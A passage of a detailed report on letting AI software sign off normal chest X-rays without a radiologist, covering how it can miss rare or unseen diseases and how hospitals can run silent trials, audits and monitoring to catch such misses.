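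Unknown diseases may be even harder to detect in chest X-rays than unknown objects are in photographs. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that methods for detecting new kinds of object respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. This often works for photographs, because an unknown animal lacks the features of every known one. But a healthy chest also lacks the features of every listed disease, so if the hypothesis holds for X-rays, these methods may struggle to distinguish an unknown disease from a normal chest.

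If the software cannot distinguish a certain disease from a healthy chest at all, it will sign off the same share of X-rays with that disease as of normal ones. At the three thresholds in the second Danish study, it would sign off 24.5%, 47.1% and 52.7% of cases of the disease, although its overall sensitivity was 99.9%, 99.0% and 98.0%. The strictest threshold produces roughly half as many of these misses as the loosest, but only because it roughly halves all sign-offs. The disease is still present in the same share of the X-rays reported as normal.

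### What uncertainty estimates can and cannot add

The simplest measure of uncertainty is how close an X-ray's score is to the middle of the scale. This doesn't help detect missed disease, because an X-ray showing disease that scores 0.01 counts as a confident normal by definition.

A more elaborate method, Monte Carlo dropout, analyses the same image many times with random parts of the network switched off. If the results vary, the prediction is unstable. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a classifier of eight chest X-ray findings trained on 137,593 images. Using the classifier's score alone to detect its errors gave an AUC of 0.74, and adding the variation over 30 runs raised it to 0.77. They also passed the results to an AI agent that had to accept each finding or ask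 for further checks. When the agent received a yes-or-no warning instead of the raw numbers, its confident misdiagnoses on the less reliable findings fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

This improvement in detecting errors is real but small, and it was measured at a single institution on findings the classifier had been trained on. The method can also fail, as it did on cough recordings in *SECURE-AI* (2026). Measured uncertainty there was about 21% lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. The network made the same errors on every repeated run, so the runs didn't vary enough to reveal them. The same could well happen with an unlisted disease that the classifier has learned to treat as normal.

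Developers can also train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), such an ensemble was much less prone than dropout to confident errors on unfamiliar classes. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the idea to chest X-rays with nine networks, but all nine were trained and tested on the NIH collection, so the results can't show what happens with diseases outside it. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles do not solve the underlying problem. Networks that have learned from the same labels can all make the same mistake, and red dot, which averages several networks, has no special protection against this.

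### Training on "abnormal" instead of a list

Developers can avoid relying on a list of diseases by training the software directly on normal and abnormal X-rays. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google did this with 250,066 X-rays from five Indian cities. They took the normal examples from reports that used a standard text for normal scans, and the abnormal ones from reports with no wording that indicated a normal scan. Any disease a radiologist had reported therefore counted as abnormal, even if nobody had listed it beforehand.

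To test the software on diseases that were new to it, the researchers removed all known tuberculosis cases from the training data, which already predated COVID-19. They then ran the software on two sets of patients for each disease. The counts of missed cases below are calculated from the published rates.

| Patients | With the disease | Called normal | Disease among those called normal | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
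|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, Shenzhen | 241 of 462 | 199 | about 24 | 90% | 80% | 0.95 |
| Tuberculosis, Maryland | 53 of 133 | 51 | 1 | 98% | 63% | 0.97 |
| COVID-19, first Chicago hospital | 583 of 1,819 | 109 | about 16 | 97% | 8% | 0.68 |
| COVID-19, second Chicago hospital | 290 of 605 | 59 | about 26 | 91% | 10% | 0.65 |

The training data did not include tuberculosis, but the software recognised it well because many diseases in the data cause the same signs: shadows in the lung, fluid around the lung and enlarged lymph nodes. Nabulsi and colleagues point out that they tested unseen diseases, not unseen imaging features. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the software would recognise a disease that looks like nothing in the training data.

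The software reached similarly high sensitivities for COVID-19 by flagging nearly everyone. At the second hospital, it called about 9% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients normal, so a normal report barely changed the likelihood that a patient had COVID-19. One reason is that many infected patients have normal X-rays. Another is that 25% to 32% of the uninfected patients had other abnormalities. When the researchers tested only whether the software could tell abnormal images from normal ones, the AUC was 0.86 at both hospitals.

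Nabulsi and colleagues set the software's threshold for each disease using 200 X-rays from one of the two sites, including some from patients who had the disease. A hospital would not have this advantage with an unknown disease. The researchers also removed tuberculosis cases from the training data by searching the reports, so some unreported cases may have remained.

The software did better than the radiologists on X-rays showing an abnormality outside the researchers' own list, such as a mass next to the root of the lung, which supports this approach for uncommon findings. That group also included X-rays on which the radiologists agreed that something was wrong but not on what it was. Even so, a broad "abnormal" label does not guarantee that the software learns every disease under it. A disease that appears in 1 of 10,000 X-rays would have about 25 examples in a training set of this size,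 and missing all 25 would hardly affect the training result.

### Hiding known diseases from the software

Researchers can also study the problem by deliberately withholding some diseases during training. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) used a public collection of 224,316 X-rays. They kept the labels for consolidation, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart, and treated six other categories as unseen, including fractures, collapsed lungs and lung lesions. They trained one version of the software without any X-rays showing the six, another on those X-rays without the six labels, and a control version on all the X-rays and labels. They then compared the three versions on 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists.

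When an X-ray showed only unseen diseases, the AUC for telling disease from no disease was 0.937 for the software trained without X-rays of those diseases and 0.957 for the control. The software rated an X-ray with an unseen disease as less likely to show disease than a healthy one in 6.3% of pairs, compared with 4.3% for the control, or about 50% more errors. Shi and colleagues warn that software may report an unseen disease as "no disease" when it appears alone. If a patient also had one of the three seen diseases, the AUC was 0.997, because the seen disease was enough to mark the X-ray as abnormal.

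Across all the test X-rays, the AUC fell only from 0.980 to 0.975. A hospital that saw just this overall figure would have little reason to suspect a problem.

The version that trained on the X-rays without their labels did as well as the control, at 0.957. This does not reproduce the danger of an incomplete list, because the researchers removed the names of the six diseases but kept the original "No Disease" label. An X-ray showing only a collapsed lung still did not count as healthy, as it would in a system that treats every unlabelled X-ray as normal. The six diseases were also fairly common, and some look similar to the three that were still labelled.

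### Newer software and foundation models

In the later competitions, Lin and colleagues set a harder task. They gave entrants 258,871 X-rays labelled for 40 findings to train their software, then tested it on five findings that had no training labels: bullae (air-filled spaces in the lung), disease of the heart muscle, changes at the root of the lung, thin bones and a curved spine. The best AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the 40 labelled findings. The 0.74 overstates how well the software detects unseen findings, because the winning team had searched the radiology reports for examples of the five.

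Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, repeated the exercise with 30 labelled and six unlabelled findings, which included enlarged lymph nodes and goitre. Good results on the labelled findings were a poor guide to results on the unlabelled ones. The winning team's AUC was 0.93 for labelled findings and 0.81 for unlabelled ones, while the runner-up scored 0.92 and 0.67. Teams from fourth place down scored at or close to 0.5 on the unlabelled findings.

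Dong and colleagues attribute the winner's lead to a foundation model, a large network that learns general patterns from many images before anyone adapts it to a task. In this case, the images were probably paired with text. A model trained that way can connect a written description of goitre with an image even if no training image has that label. This is the most promising result so far for unseen diseases. But the winner did badly on a measure that depends on a fixed cut-off, scoring lower than the runner-up. It could rank the X-rays but could not reliably decide which ones showed the finding. For a truly unknown disease, a hospital has no examples to help it choose a better cut-off.

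The AUCs from these competitions do not estimate how often an autonomous product would sign off a disease such as goitre as normal, because the tasks differ. The entrants knew which findings to look for, which made their task easier than noticing an unknown disease. But they also had to identify the particular finding, while an autonomous system only has to notice that something is wrong.

Foundation models also vary a lot from one rare finding to the next. *Med-AR* (2026) compares ten models, several of them foundation models for chest X-rays. Their scores for recognising a normal X-ray were all between 0.83 and 0.88 out of 1, but scores for a mass in the central part of the chest ranged from 0.65 to 0.86. The model that scored highest for a single lung nodule (0.89) was among the weaker ones for the central mass (0.69). A larger version of the study's own model did better on the mass than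 the smaller version but worse on the nodule. Results on specific diseases are therefore still needed when a vendor says its product uses a foundation model.

### Why ordinary validation cannot settle the matter

Suppose a disease appears in 1 of 10,000 chest X-rays. The chance that a random test set of 10,000 contains no case at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The earlier Danish study, with 1,529 X-rays, would have had an 86% chance of including no cases. The chance would be 92% for the smallest set in the review by Vasilev and colleagues, which had 810 X-rays. A hospital would need about 30,000 X-rays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

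One case is far too few to measure sensitivity. Even with 30 cases and no misses, the true miss rate for this disease could be as high as about 10%. Finding 30 cases would take about 300,000 consecutive X-rays, nearly five times as many as in the NHS silent trial.

Missing every case of a rare disease would barely change overall sensitivity. In a set of 10,000 X-rays of which 5,000 are abnormal, each additional miss lowers sensitivity by 0.02 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of overall sensitivity.

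Diseases that are individually rare can together appear in many X-rays. If 100 diseases each appear in 1 of 10,000 X-rays, and no patient has more than one, then 100 of the 10,000 X-rays show a rare disease. If 5,000 of the 10,000 are abnormal, software with an overall sensitivity of 99% misses 50 of them, and all 50 could be X-rays that show rare diseases. The software would then meet a 99% sensitivity target and detect every common disease while reporting half of the rare disease cases as normal.

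Test-set labelling can also hide these misses, because language software that recognises only a fixed list of findings may class a report of an unlisted disease as normal. Rereading the reports, as in Oulu, guards against this, but the 1,499 X-rays checked there were unlikely to include any particular rare disease.

### Weak subgroups within a labelled disease

The same problem can be hidden within a single label, because one label may cover findings that look very different. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays with nodules, 900 in clear lung and 100 behind the heart. If the software flags 99% of the first group and 60% of the second, its overall sensitivity for nodules is 95.1%, even though it misses 40 of the 100 nodules behind the heart.

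The software may also learn to recognise something that accompanies a disease instead of the disease itself. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the training data already have a chest drain, the software can score well by recognising the drain. It would then be least reliable for patients who have no drain yet because nobody has diagnosed the collapse.

Researchers can check the subgroups they think of, such as inpatients and outpatients, but they may miss the one that matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a way to find weak groups without labels, by clustering X-rays according to the coarse and fine patterns in the image. In tests on three collections and three findings, the AUC in the unusual clusters differed from the overall AUC by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 for two established methods.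 For consolidation, where the overall AUC was about 0.8, a drop of 0.10 would take the classifier a third of the way to guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. The method can direct a hospital to X-rays that deserve a closer look, but a person still has to work out what the images have in common, which may be an old machine rather than a form of disease.

### Collections enriched with rare cases

Consecutive X-rays contain too few cases of rare diseases, but hospitals and vendors can collect more from specialist clinics, disease registers and later CT scans. Thirty confirmed cases of one disease would show whether the software reports most of them as normal or hardly any. A hospital should ask for the number of cases and misses for each disease, because a single combined sensitivity could hide a disease that the software usually misses.

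Such a collection cannot show what share of normal reports would be wrong, because the mix of patients is artificial. Its cases may also be too easy to detect if doctors found them through striking X-rays. If all the rare cases come from one specialist hospital and the normal X-rays from another, the software may appear to detect a disease when it is responding to differences between the hospitals' X-ray machines.

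Adding rare cases to the training data helps with those diseases, but there may not be enough real examples. One team in the 2024 competition generated 100 artificial images for each rare finding. Its average precision for findings in fewer than 1% of X-rays was 0.136, the same as that of a team that gave rare findings more weight in training instead. Both teams scored about 0.57 on the common findings. The artificial images did not close the gap between rare and common findings, although that gap exaggerates how much worse the models were at detecting rare ones, because average precision tends to fall as a finding becomes rarer.

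A vendor that claims to detect unseen diseases should show that they were absent from its training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used test of unfamiliar images counted a class from the training data as unseen. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. The mistake had made the method look worse than it was, but a similar mistake with chest X-rays could easily make software look better than it is, because a disease should be easier to flag if the software has already trained on it.

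### Detectors of unusual images

A second program could send X-rays that look unlike the training data to a human. False alarms would do little harm, since a human would just read those X-rays as usual. If the program flagged 5% of healthy X-rays and 30% of those with diseases absent from the training data, the hospital would lose 5% of its correct automated normal reports and avoid 30% of these misses. That may be worthwhile, but most X-rays with such diseases would still get a normal report.

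Li and colleagues explain why it is hard to do much better with the classifier's own features. In tests with photographs, they found that using only the most informative features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features varied with the type of unfamiliar image, and nobody can choose them for an unanticipated disease. Even a detector trained on examples of the unfamiliar images could not separate all of them from familiar ones.

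Detection also depends on the type of unusual feature. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods for detecting unusual images and found that most did worse when the unusual feature did not resemble what the classifier normally looks for. With a classifier of red skin lesions, one method's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones. By analogy, a detector built on software that looks for white shadows in the lung might detect an unusual white shadow but miss an unusual change in a bone.

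Results from photographs may not carry over to medicine. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using tissue samples, endoscopy and brain scans. They concluded that the method that works best on photographs would probably perform poorly on medical images. They did not test chest X-rays, so a hospital would need evidence of how the detector performs in actual use.

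Some of the lost information may be recoverable. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that training shrinks features that would help to distinguish known from unknown classes, and they improved detection by using the features from both before and after the shrinking. Shi and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect in chest X-rays. Their detector of unseen diseases had an AUC of 0.873 with the network's second-to-last layer and 0.860 with its final output, but this gain was small, and they had trained the detector on labelled examples of the "unseen" diseases.

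Another approach is to train a detector only on healthy X-rays and treat any deviation as suspicious. *AUCp* (2026) does this with 3,851 normal X-rays from one collection and 4,000 from another. This approach is the most direct answer to the labelling problem because it needs no list of diseases. But the paper tests it on lung opacities and other familiar abnormalities, not rare diseases. Healthy chests also differ a lot with age, build and posture, so a detector strict enough to catch a subtle disease may also flag a large share of healthy X-rays.

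### Scope checks and patient history

Scope and image-quality checks, such as those in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, stop only images that are unsuitable for the software, so a sharp, well-positioned X-ray of an adult passes even if it shows a rare tumour.

The patient's history is more useful because it does not depend on the image. A hospital can send X-rays to a human whenever the patient has had cancer, has a weakened immune system, is coughing up blood, has been exposed to tuberculosis or asbestos, or already attends a clinic for an unusual lung disease. During an outbreak, it can add fever or recent travel to the list. These patients are more likely to have something serious, and the rule works even if the software was never trained on the disease.

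Having a human read the X-rays of patients with a relevant history can mean giving up few automated sign-offs. Suppose a trust takes 140,000 X-rays a year, a disease appears in 14 of them, and half of those 14 patients belong to the 5% with a relevant history. If a human reads the X-rays of that 5%, they will see seven of the 14, and the software will lose about one in 20 of its sign-offs, or fewer if it already signs off a smaller share of these patients' X-rays.

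The rule works only if someone records the history in a form a computer can use, and a request that just says "cough" will not trigger it. It also can't protect the other seven patients, whose X-ray may be the first sign that anything is wrong. For them, the remaining safeguard is a doctor who doubts the normal report and asks a radiologist to look at the image.

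## Going live and auditing the normal reports

A doctor who questions a normal report may save that patient from a missed diagnosis, but a hospital can't use such queries to measure how often the software is wrong, because most doctors have no reason to doubt the report. Hospitals usually find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one reader's opinion with another's. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits stop working once radiologists no longer read the X-rays. A hospital should therefore collect most of its evidence while radiologists still read every X-ray, and decide before they stop how it will look for missed findings.

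### From past X-rays to unsupervised sign-off

It makes sense to start with a test on past X-rays, which puts no patient at risk. Before going further, the hospital should know what share of X-rays the AI would sign off and have a list of its misses, graded by radiologists who don't work for the vendor. It should also have fixed the threshold and, before seeing the results, written down how many serious misses it would accept, because a limit set afterward can be adjusted to pass almost any result.

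The next stage is a silent trial on live X-rays. Radiologists still report every X-ray, so the hospital can compare their reports with the software's results. The trial also shows whether the hospital's systems send every image to the software, whether the scope check stops children's and bedside X-rays, and how often the software fails to return a result. Two radiologists should also reread a random sample of the X-rays that the software and the original radiologist both called normal, to look for findings they both missed.

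Somerset NHS Foundation Trust tested red dot on live X-rays before letting it sign any off. Building Better Healthcare's *Somerset trust cuts cancer referral pathway with AI* (2022) reports that over three months the software classed 562 of 3,794 X-rays (14.8%) as high-confidence normals. Radiologists disagreed with 13 of these classifications but considered none of the disagreements clinically significant. With a sample of only 562, the true rate of significant misses could still have been about 0.5%.

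A trial has to be much larger to rule out a rate like that. Suppose the true rate of serious misses is 0.25% of sign-offs, as in the NHS silent trial, and the hospital wants to show that it is below 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of showing this, the hospital needs about 3,900 sign-offs, of which no more than 12 can be serious misses. Software that signs off 20% of X-rays would have to process almost 20,000 to reach that number. Storey and colleagues had 12,422 X-rays that the software called normal, but collecting them took a year and five hospital sites.

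In supervised sign-off, the software writes the normal reports and a radiologist checks every one. Checking a report before it goes out protects the patient better than checking it afterwards, but the doctor gets the result later. Before ending these checks, the hospital should show that serious misses have stayed within its limit and that staff can withdraw a wrong report and reach the patient in time. It should also test the radiologists, who may stop looking carefully because a miss rate of 0.25% means they see only one serious miss in every 400 reports. It can do this by adding X-rays with known abnormalities to the list and counting how many the radiologists correct.

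A hospital needs legal permission to let the software sign off X-rays unsupervised, and UK hospitals do not have it. The hospital also needs a working audit, a named person with the authority to switch the software off, and enough radiologists to resume reporting those X-rays if that happens.

### Oxipit's plan for ChestLink

Oxipit describes a similar sequence. ChestLink first analyses the hospital's past X-rays and reports, perhaps a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many X-rays it could sign off. Staff examine possible misses one by one. ChestLink then runs in the background while radiologists report as usual, and teams from Oxipit and the hospital analyse any mismatches. Finally, it reports alone, with the same audit tools and periodic audits. A dashboard lets the hospital trace every X-ray ChestLink has reported.

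The order of the stages is sensible, but Oxipit's description sets no minimum duration, number of X-rays or acceptable miss rate for any of them. Comparing ChestLink's reports with radiologists' reports also can't reveal findings that both missed. Once ChestLink reports alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its own, so the hospital relies on periodic audits to find misses. It should ask how many X-rays those audits cover and who reads them. Oxipit's staff can help explain a mismatch, but they have an interest in the outcome and should not decide whether it counts as a miss.

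### The medical algorithmic audit

University Hospitals Birmingham evaluated ChestLink with the medical algorithmic audit, a method that researchers at the trust and the University of Birmingham helped develop. The university's *AI in health* describes safety as a joint responsibility of users and developers.

Staff begin the audit by defining what the software is for, which patients it covers and which errors would harm them. They then map every step from the X-ray room to the doctor who acts on the report, including the people and computer systems involved. For each step they ask what could go wrong, using an engineering technique called failure modes and effects analysis. They test for the failures that worry them most, fix what they can, and repeat the audit at intervals or after a change.

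A common form of failure analysis scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. Suppose staff give 6, 4 and 3 to a bedside X-ray that gets past the scope check, which makes 72. A confidently missed tumour might get 9, 2 and 10, which makes 180. The missed tumour takes priority although it is rarer, because nothing in routine work would reveal the mistake. These scores are invented, but real ones are also partly guesswork, so they are better for setting priorities than for estimating risk.

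In the fellowship profile *Sonam Vadera*, Vadera says the work in Birmingham included a failure analysis, a case-by-case review of discordant X-rays, and a search for patterns in the errors, both overall and within subgroups. The method depends on people thinking of the right failures. A team that worries about nodules behind the heart will test for them, but it can't list a disease that nobody expects. The method also takes money and staff. In the interview *Oxipit's Dr. Aditya Kale*, the radiologist who led the audit says hospitals find it very difficult to get the resources for a robust test.

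### Red dot in two NHS trusts

Smith and colleagues have published the most detailed results from live sign-off. Somerset had used red dot since December 2022, and Calderdale and Huddersfield since March 2023. The study covers all 4,654 GP-requested X-rays of adults that red dot processed from 1 April to 13 May 2023. The 4,076 patients had an average age of 62.

The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that red dot signed off 20% at each trust, which gave 930 high-confidence normals. The auditing radiologists found 36 of these (3.9%) abnormal: 16 of 403 in Somerset and 20 of 527 in Calderdale and Huddersfield. The auditors read only X-rays that red dot had signed off, so the live thresholds were probably at least as loose as the adjusted ones. If so, the trusts may have received more than 36 wrong normal reports in those six weeks.

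| What red dot missed | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Long-standing bone findings, such as extra ribs, old rib fractures and dense spots | 10 |
| Poor images: lower corners of the lungs missing (4), tops of the lungs missing (3), patient rotated (2) | 9 |
| Azygos lobe, a harmless variation of the right lung | 3 |
| Displaced windpipe | 1 |
| Other abnormalities, including a partly collapsed lung | 13 |

The poor images counted as misses because nobody could tell from them whether the chest was normal.

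The auditors judged that none of the 36 was clinically significant, meaning that none could indicate a serious illness. The study lists seven significant findings: an enlarged lung root, a mass, a nodule, fluid around the lung, air around the lung, fluid within the lungs and air under the skin. The list omits consolidation, so a missed pneumonia might not have counted as significant. It also omits a displaced windpipe, which a mass can cause.

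Staff at the trusts said clinicians would not have reported many of the 36 findings as abnormal. The researchers therefore recounted using a looser definition of normal, which accepted mild congenital anomalies, normal variants, small old scars, old rib fractures, slightly poor images and some other benign findings. That left 22 misses, or 2.4% of the sign-offs. The looser definition is probably closer to everyday reporting, but the researchers adopted it after seeing the misses. Accepting a slightly poor image is also harder to defend than accepting an old fracture, because the missing or distorted part of the lung may contain disease.

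The researchers' financial ties to Behold.ai are one reason for caution. Another is that one of the three auditing radiologists read 84.4% of the sign-offs, so the count depends heavily on one person's judgement.

The auditors checked 99.3% of the sign-offs within 24 hours of the hospital submitting the X-ray, so the trusts could correct a wrong report quickly and the software's decision was never final. The study shows what red dot missed over six weeks of supervised sign-off, but not what happens to patients when nobody looks at the X-ray again.

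### No published results from unsupervised use

No site appears to have published results from letting AI sign off X-rays without a full check by radiologists. According to DOTmed, Oxipit had expected ChestLink to start working autonomously in early 2023. In April 2026 its new owner, Sectra, called ChestLink one of the most clinically validated examples of autonomous AI in radiology, but gave no results from unsupervised use.

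Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, tests on about 20,000 X-rays showed that ChestLink could sign off 15% to 20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital has not adopted fully autonomous reporting because Dutch law requires a doctor to validate the result. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at the Vestre Viken health trust in Norway, in which ChestLink would write preliminary normal reports for radiologists. The trust described use without a radiologist's review as a future goal.

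The largest prospective study by far comes from Moscow. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, by Vasilev, reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of the 575,549 screening X-rays that three AI products sorted. But radiologists still read the X-rays, and the AI results did not affect anyone's care, so this was in effect a silent trial. The only other prospective study in the review by Vasilev and colleagues took place at a Singapore hospital, where radiologists approved the reports.

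Some hospitals outside the UK may already use ChestLink without checking every report. Any that do could provide the evidence other hospitals lack if they looked for missed findings and published the results.

### What a random audit can detect

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. Suppose a hospital signs off 10,000 X-rays a year and the serious miss rate is 0.25%, so that 25 normal reports leave out a serious finding. If radiologists audit 5% of the sign-offs, or 500 X-rays, they can expect to find 500 × 0.0025 = 1.25 of the 25. The chance that they find none is

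(1 − 0.0025)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 29%

A year with no serious misses in the audit is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 serious misses a year.

The audit also has to show whether the software is getting worse. The table is based on the hospital setting an alarm for when the audit finds a certain number of serious misses in a year. The hospital chooses a number that an unchanged service would reach in at most one year in 20. For the 5% audit, that number is four.

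| Share audited | X-rays read | Serious misses expected | Chance of finding none | Chance of an alarm if the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.25 | 29% | 24% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 38% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 54% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 25 | almost 0% | 99% |

If the miss rate doubled, a hospital auditing 5% of the normal reports would fail to notice in three years out of four. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the auditor sees every serious finding. If the auditor sees only 80% of them, the expected number detected falls from 1.25 to 1 and the chance of detecting none rises to 37%.

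Hospitals can learn more from small audits by pooling their results. Twenty hospitals of this size that each audit 5% would together read 10,000 X-rays and could expect to find 25 serious misses. The pooled results would show whether the product has become less safe in general, but a problem with one hospital's X-ray machine could go unnoticed.

A hospital can also count minor misses. At red dot's rate of 3.9%, an audit of 500 X-rays would find about 19 misses of all grades and would detect a doubling of that rate more than nine times in ten. Counting minor misses gives a useful early warning if they rise together with serious ones, as they might after a change of machine or threshold. It would give no warning of a new disease that the software can't recognise.

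The auditors should not know which X-rays they are auditing. Nash and colleagues propose giving radiologists some random normal X-rays so they keep their sense of what normal looks like, and having trainees report some of the X-rays the AI called normal for practice. If the hospital mixes these X-rays into the ordinary worklist and hides the AI's result, these readings can also serve as an audit.

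### Borderline scores, a second AI and later diagnoses

Radiologists would find more misses per X-ray if they audited the sign-offs with scores closest to the threshold. Suppose ten of the 25 serious misses are among the 500 highest-scoring sign-offs. Auditing those 500 would find up to ten serious misses, compared with about one in 500 random sign-offs. That would help the hospital decide whether to tighten the threshold. But the other 15 misses, including the AI's confident errors, would go undetected every year. The hospital also couldn't calculate its overall miss rate from such a sample, so any audit of borderline scores should be in addition to a random audit.

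A second AI can check every sign-off and add little work for staff, because a radiologist reads only the X-rays on which the two products disagree. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Moscow data in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*. Of the 315,491 X-rays that the three products had called normal, 411 were misses. The researchers ran each miss through a different product, which flagged 130 of the 411 (31.6%). Among the 290 clinically significant misses, it flagged 74, leaving 216. It did worst on small shadows that could be nodules, flagging only 11 of 78.

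The result depended heavily on which product did the checking. One product flagged 130 of the 358 X-rays that the other two had missed. When the researchers gave that product's own 53 misses to one of the others, the second product also missed all 53. A hospital should test the exact pair of products it plans to use, in the order it plans to use them.

In their review, Vasilev and colleagues expect two independent products to eliminate clinically significant errors. The Moscow figures contradict this, since three quarters of the significant misses remained. The experiment included only missed X-rays, so it can't show how many correct sign-offs the second product would have sent back to radiologists.

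The hospital can also check the sign-offs against later diagnoses. Each month, it can search its records for patients who had a CT scan, a hospital admission for pneumonia or a cancer diagnosis after a signed-off X-ray. A radiologist then reviews the X-ray to judge whether the disease was visible, ideally without knowing the diagnosis and with the X-ray mixed in with others. This search covers all 10,000 sign-offs and can find both confident errors and double misses.

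But searching the records is slow. In LungIMPACT, half of the cancers missed by both the AI and the radiologist took more than 177 days to be found. If the hospital in the example had the same delay, it would sign off almost 5,000 more X-rays in those 177 days. The search also misses undiagnosed illnesses and patients who go to another hospital. It therefore works best alongside a random audit, which can find a missed pneumonia or fracture within days.

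### Monitoring and suspension

In March 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists published the main UK guidance on checking AI in use, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. The guidance covers imaging AI in general and has no separate rules for software that reports on its own. It advises each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, who regularly updates the clinical director. IR(ME)R also requires the department to keep an inventory of its AI products, with the version in use and the year it was installed.

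The guidance divides monitoring into people, process and product. For autonomous reporting, a hospital could check whether doctors know they can question a normal report, whether the software receives all the right X-rays and no others, and how many abnormalities it misses. The College recommends comparing AI results with pathology or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. It also recommends analysing the results for each scanner separately and watching for changes in the patient population and repeated types of error.

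Departments should report incidents, including near misses, through their hospital's system and the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved. Nash and colleagues warn that hospitals report few incidents with medical devices, so a year without reports doesn't show that the software is safe.

In one hypothetical case in the guidance, a radiographer notices bleeding on a child's brain scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming the AI will. The AI is not approved for children, and the report comes hours late. A radiographer who sees a suspicious shadow while taking a chest X-ray should likewise be able to send the image straight to a radiologist, whatever score the software gives it.

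The College lets each department decide how often to audit, how large a sample to use and what results should trigger action. It suggests that a rise in disagreements between AI and radiologists, or a fall in sensitivity, could lead to closer monitoring, more sampling or temporary suspension. In its example, the disagreement rate for air around the lung rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles. The department reviews those cases and monitors all such findings more closely until it knows the cause.

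A hospital with unsupervised sign-off can measure disagreement only in its audit sample, so it also needs figures that are available every day. The most useful is the share of X-rays that the software signs off. If the software processes 1,000 X-rays a week and normally signs off 200, chance alone will usually keep the number between 175 and 225. A week with 260 needs an explanation, such as a change in the patients, a new machine or a fault. A steady share is less informative, because serious misses are too few to affect it.

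The hospital should write its suspension rules before going live. It could stop sign-off at once if the scope check lets through X-rays it should have stopped, if the software or threshold changes without notice, or if the audit reaches its alarm level. It should investigate every serious miss, but stopping the service after one miss would make little sense if the hospital has accepted a rate that implies 25 a year.

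During a suspension, radiologists read all new X-rays and may also have to reread old ones. If audits are quarterly and one finds a fault, it could affect up to 2,500 reports that the AI has signed off since the previous audit. The hospital can narrow down which reports to check only if it has stored the score, threshold, software version and X-ray machine for each one.

### After a software update or a new machine

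A software update can change the results even if the threshold stays the same. The College describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade of the X-ray system's software tripled the share of women whom the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. A new threshold solved the problem. In another case, the old and new versions of a program for measuring lung nodules on CT found different numbers of nodules in 80% of scans. For about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

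The breast screening problem was easy to notice because it created more work. In autonomous chest X-ray reporting, an upgrade could also lower the abnormality scores. The software would then report more X-rays as normal, leaving radiologists with fewer to read, and staff might take this for an improvement.

Before a new version of the AI goes live, the hospital should run it on stored X-rays that the old version has already scored, including all known misses. Radiologists need to read only the X-rays that the old version sent to a human and the new one would report as normal. If there are many of these, or if any show serious disease, the hospital should recalibrate the threshold and repeat the silent trial. Catching the known misses is not enough to approve the new version, because the vendor may have trained it on those X-rays.

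The software is harder to test on a new X-ray machine because the hospital has no stored images from that machine. Radiologists should read all of its X-rays until the software has completed a silent trial on them. Meanwhile, the software can continue to sign off normal X-rays from the other machines.

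## Weighing the misses against the work saved

Silent trials, audits and checks after each update take staff time, and a hospital has to subtract that from the time sign-off saves. The main argument for going ahead anyway is the shortage of radiologists. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the NHS lacks the equivalent of 2,313 full-time consultants, and more than a million imaging studies in 2024/25 missed the 28-day reporting target. Among radiology clinical directors, 79% knew of patients who had got worse because of delays caused by staff shortages. Vasilev and colleagues add that radiologists who spend most of their time on normal X-rays may become more likely to overlook an abnormal one.

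The argument against autonomous reporting is that the AI misses findings a radiologist would have caught, while saving radiologists only the X-rays that are quickest to read. Whether the saved work justifies the misses depends on what the patient would otherwise have received, which could be a specialist's report within days, a specialist's report weeks late, or no report.

### Compared with a prompt report

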